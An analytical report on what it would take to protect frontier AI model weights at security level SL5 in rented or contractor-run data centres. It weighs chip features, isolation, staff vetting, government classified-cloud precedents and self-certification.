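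The AI chips are the hardest part to buy. The draft calls for chips that keep weights secret even when an attacker controls the server around them. Each chip would block the server from accessing its memory, encrypt its traffic to other chips, resist physical tampering and run only signed code. Current chips, including NVIDIA's Blackwell, do not meet these requirements.

Even if a chip runs only signed code, an attacker who controls the server might combine several approved operations in a way that leaks the weights. The chip could check that operations run in an approved order, or the developer could allow only large blocks of code that it has checked for leaks. It isn't known whether either method would work for normal training.

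Chip makers have to add such features before they finalise a design, years before delivery. A developer that rents machines may not be the chip maker's customer, in which case it has to persuade a neocloud or leasing company to ask NVIDIA for the features. A developer renting Amazon's or Google's own chips can ask the designer directly.

The task force behind the draft wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. This first version covers only the measures that take years to prepare. Its contributors include Anthropic's Jason Clinton and the security chiefs of OpenAI and the neocloud Fluidstack, though they don't necessarily endorse it.

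### Three arrangements against eight requirements

Nothing in the draft requires the developer to own the building, so the arrangement can be tested on control instead of ownership. The table compares three:

- an ordinary cloud region that many customers share;
- a building that a provider runs for one developer;
- a site built to the developer's design, where a contractor supplies the guards and technicians but the developer controls the network, firmware, keys and door system.

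"Enforceable" means the developer can impose the requirement technically and check it with its own staff. "Trust" means meeting the requirement depends on a contract and the operator's honesty. "Unavailable" means the arrangement can't currently meet the requirement. The ratings are judgements based on what providers normally offer.

| Requirement in the draft | Ordinary cloud region | Provider's dedicated building | Purpose-built site |
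|---|---|---|---|
| No connection to outside networks | Unavailable | Trust | Enforceable |
| Hardware limit on data leaving the enclave | Unavailable | Trust | Enforceable |
| Only tested and signed software on the servers | Trust | Trust | Enforceable |
| Government-grade construction | Unavailable | Trust, if planned from the start | Enforceable |
| Shielded racks | Unavailable | Trust | Enforceable |
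| Top-tier vetting for anyone unescorted | Unavailable | Trust | Trust |
| AI chips that shut out the server | Unavailable | Unavailable | Unavailable |
| Certification of the finished site | Unavailable | Trust | Trust |

An ordinary cloud region can't meet the highest security levels because it exists to connect many customers to shared services, and the provider can't isolate it from the outside world for one of them.

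In a dedicated building, the developer doesn't share space with other customers, but the provider still controls nearly everything else. A hyperscaler could disconnect the building from its central control plane, but the developer would have to rely on the hyperscaler's assurance that no hidden connection remained. Having to trust the operator is a particularly serious problem at Colossus 1, where the operator is a competitor.

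The purpose-built site does best, but its "Enforceable" rating holds only if the developer keeps its own inspectors and sensors there, because the technicians work for another company. A contractor's employee could run a cable around the device that limits outgoing data. Anthropic Direct, under which partners continue to manage the sites, could resemble either the second or the third arrangement, depending on who controls the network, the firmware and physical access.

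The same comparison is more favourable for SL3, because most of its physical measures are things that good providers already do or could agree to. A developer may still be unable to confirm them, because RAND's SL3 includes ongoing attempts to break into the facility as a test, which hyperscalers don't normally let customers make. SL4 probably needs at least a dedicated building, since the developer has to put hardware limits and special interfaces on the provider's network.

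### Evidence that outside operators can do it

The best precedent is the US government's practice of paying commercial companies to run clouds that hold its classified data. Since 2014, Amazon has run one for the intelligence agencies that is cut off from the internet. In December 2022, the Defense Department chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to share a contract worth up to $9 billion that covers every level of classification.

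These clouds can also hold AI models that another company developed. Microsoft said in May 2024 that it had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies. In November 2025 Amazon announced plans to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity across its secret, top secret and other government regions. That is less than a tenth of the capacity Anthropic has contracted for, but it is large enough that size alone no longer rules out comparing the two.

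The precedent shows that a company can build an isolated site, staff it with vetted people and run it for years under a customer's rules. It doesn't show how well such sites resist attackers who make them a top priority, because the government would probably keep a serious breach secret. IAPS says foreign attackers frequently breach even high-security government systems.

RAND has since become more optimistic about part of the problem. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes an SL5 site for running finished models and says it can be built today with proven technologies. The site would divide its systems into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Designers would use mathematical proofs to check the most important components.

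If requests enter through one diode and answers leave through another, an intruder can't hold a normal two-way connection over either path. The outgoing path could still leak weights slowly, so it would also need a strict limit on its data rate.

The claim that such a site "can be built" is consistent with RAND's 2024 statement that SL5 was impossible, because the new design does much less. It has limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and trial projects, and acknowledges that these limits rule out many other uses. RAND also calls for detailed design and prototypes, so the claim is an engineering judgement about a site that doesn't yet exist.

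Comer (of RAND) and Young show how designers arrive at such limits in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026). They listed the steps a data centre has to perform, removed every step and feature it could do without, and then worked out the rules needed for the remaining parts. The resulting site would have no networking, fixed software, few people and tightly controlled deliveries, and would run intermittently and tolerate delays. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside".

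If delays were acceptable, repairs could also wait for a scheduled visit, so the site would need fewer vetted technicians. A commercial service that has to answer immediately can't put off repairs in the same way.

### Obstacles in the sites developers already rent

Most rented sites were not designed for these measures. Thiergart and colleagues say that developers can't add the measures that take longest to put in place at short notice, and IAPS says that building security in from the start is simpler, cheaper and sometimes the only option. A landlord can add cameras or replace locks in a working hall, but would probably have to empty it before sealing the walls, floor and ceiling against radio signals.

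Long agreements make this worse. Anthropic has leased a campus in Kentucky from TeraWulf for twenty years, and TeraWulf is due to deliver it in 2027 and 2028, just before the task force's target. If the design doesn't already allow for shielding and separate power filtering, the campus may never be suitable for SL5.

Chips also differ in the security features they support. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a personal newsletter by elsiejang1, says that Google's TPUs didn't yet support confidential computing. If that is still true, much of Anthropic's capacity lacks a measure that RAND requires at SL4. A newsletter is weak evidence for such an important point, so a developer should get written confirmation from Google.

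Serving customers is the most serious obstacle. The public cannot reach any part of the draft's protected network. Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, that it was an open question whether a developer could keep serving models at SL5. RAND's inference design is one possible solution, but only for users who can accept its limits.

A developer that serves the same model from many regions has many copies to protect. Suppose it keeps one copy in an SL5 site and 20 more in ordinary regions, and that each of the 20 has a 1 per cent chance of being stolen in a year (an illustrative figure). If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of those 20 is stolen in a year is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent, however secure the SL5 site is.

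A model's weights are therefore only as secure as their least protected copy. SL5 on a rented or contractor-run site makes sense for a model that the developer keeps to itself, or for the months before release. Once the developer copies the weights to ordinary cloud regions around the world, an attacker can target those less secure copies instead.

### What a private company lacks

The government precedent depends on powers that no AI developer has. The state uses records that private employers can't see to investigate the people who work on classified clouds. It approves the buildings, can prosecute people who leak classified information, and can warn a contractor that a foreign intelligence service has approached its staff.

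The SL5 draft replaces government clearances with a company's own vetting and has the company's chief security officer or site security manager certify the building. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance. They also note that privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely a company can monitor its staff.

Self-certification is even weaker on a rented site. If the provider's officer certifies the building, the provider is judging itself. An officer from the developer must vouch for technicians another company employs, while the developer may be paying for machines it can't use until the officer signs.

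Private companies also can't normally buy network encryption devices as strong as those the National Security Agency certifies for the government and its contractors. They can't use a US programme of trusted chip suppliers either, unless they're working for the government.

No federal agency fills these gaps. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) notes that data centres lack the critical infrastructure designation that triggers federal coordination and security standards. As a result, no agency is responsible for studying new threats to them or leading the national response to an attack. IAPS adds that OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the intruder was acting alone. A company without access to secret intelligence is poorly placed to judge that.

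State oversight, through clearances and official approval, reduces the risk from insiders and careless providers but doesn't remove it. Edward Snowden had a government clearance and worked for a contractor when he copied large numbers of secret files in 2013. Microsoft's digital escorts and FedRAMP's approval of GCC High are more recent examples of the limits of oversight.

Thiergart argued in her talk that the government's methods are a poor fit for AI companies. Clearances take too long, and many of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens. Strictly separating information would slow research, and few leading engineers would agree to move to a remote site.

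These objections are strong for researchers but much weaker for data centre staff. Guards and technicians already work on site, and they don't need to discuss research. A contractor could hire people who qualify for a clearance, and the government would have far fewer people to investigate. Experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked government-backed checks on private-sector staff in sensitive roles among the ten most cost-effective steps in AI security.

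The precedent of classified clouds therefore partly applies. A contractor could copy a classified cloud's building, isolated network and working routines without any new law. But without official vetting and some outside authority to inspect the site, there is little reason to believe a claim that it would stop the attacker described in the draft.

A further RAND report describes four ways to provide that authority:

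- the government enforces standards on developers of high-risk models;
- the government authorises developers whose products it wants to use;
- an industry group certifies companies that comply;
- companies regulate themselves, with more help and intelligence from the government.

An industry group that certified rented sites could inspect a provider's building once on behalf of several developers. But its members would also be paying for the security it demanded. Only the first option would clearly let an outsider order a reluctant provider to make changes.

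### Where developers stood in 2025 and 2026

Thiergart gave the most specific public estimate of developers' security levels on 30 May 2025. She thought most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3, a few of the most advanced might have begun some SL4 measures, and others were much further behind. She presented this as her own assessment, since the companies don't publish their levels. She is well informed because she has worked closely with their security teams, but she also leads a project that aims to persuade them to do more.

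The estimate is about eighteen months old and covers whole companies rather than particular sites. A developer could have excellent security in its offices and still rent a cluster where the provider's technicians work alone. Any weights on that cluster would then have only the cluster's level of security.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, an undated page about the same project, says best practice at frontier developers doesn't reach SL5. It forecasts that, on the current path, AI will begin to automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

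Company statements from 2026 don't provide a better measure. In its current policy, Anthropic only recommends SL4 to the industry as a whole and doesn't claim that any rented site meets SL4 or SL5.

Outsiders may soon have more standards to check such claims against. NIST (2026) held a workshop in July whose programme included talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on adapting the government's secure-building rules to AI data centres. A finished SL3 standard would probably help most developers sooner than a perfect SL5 one, because it could define what a provider must show before a customer claims that level.

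Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (published by IFP), proposes a national effort to develop the missing tools now, even if developers don't deploy all of them immediately. Nevo argues that developing them doesn't in itself slow down AI progress. That is easier to accept for research on chips and encryption than for buildings, where somebody has to pay for shielding that may never be needed.

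A developer signing leases in late 2026 can limit that cost by preparing one building instead of all of them. The contract for that building should specify the construction standard before work begins. It should also give the developer control of the network and firmware and the right to replace the operator's staff with people the developer has vetted. Without those rights, a developer that decides in 2028 to move to SL5 within six months would first have to renegotiate with its landlord.
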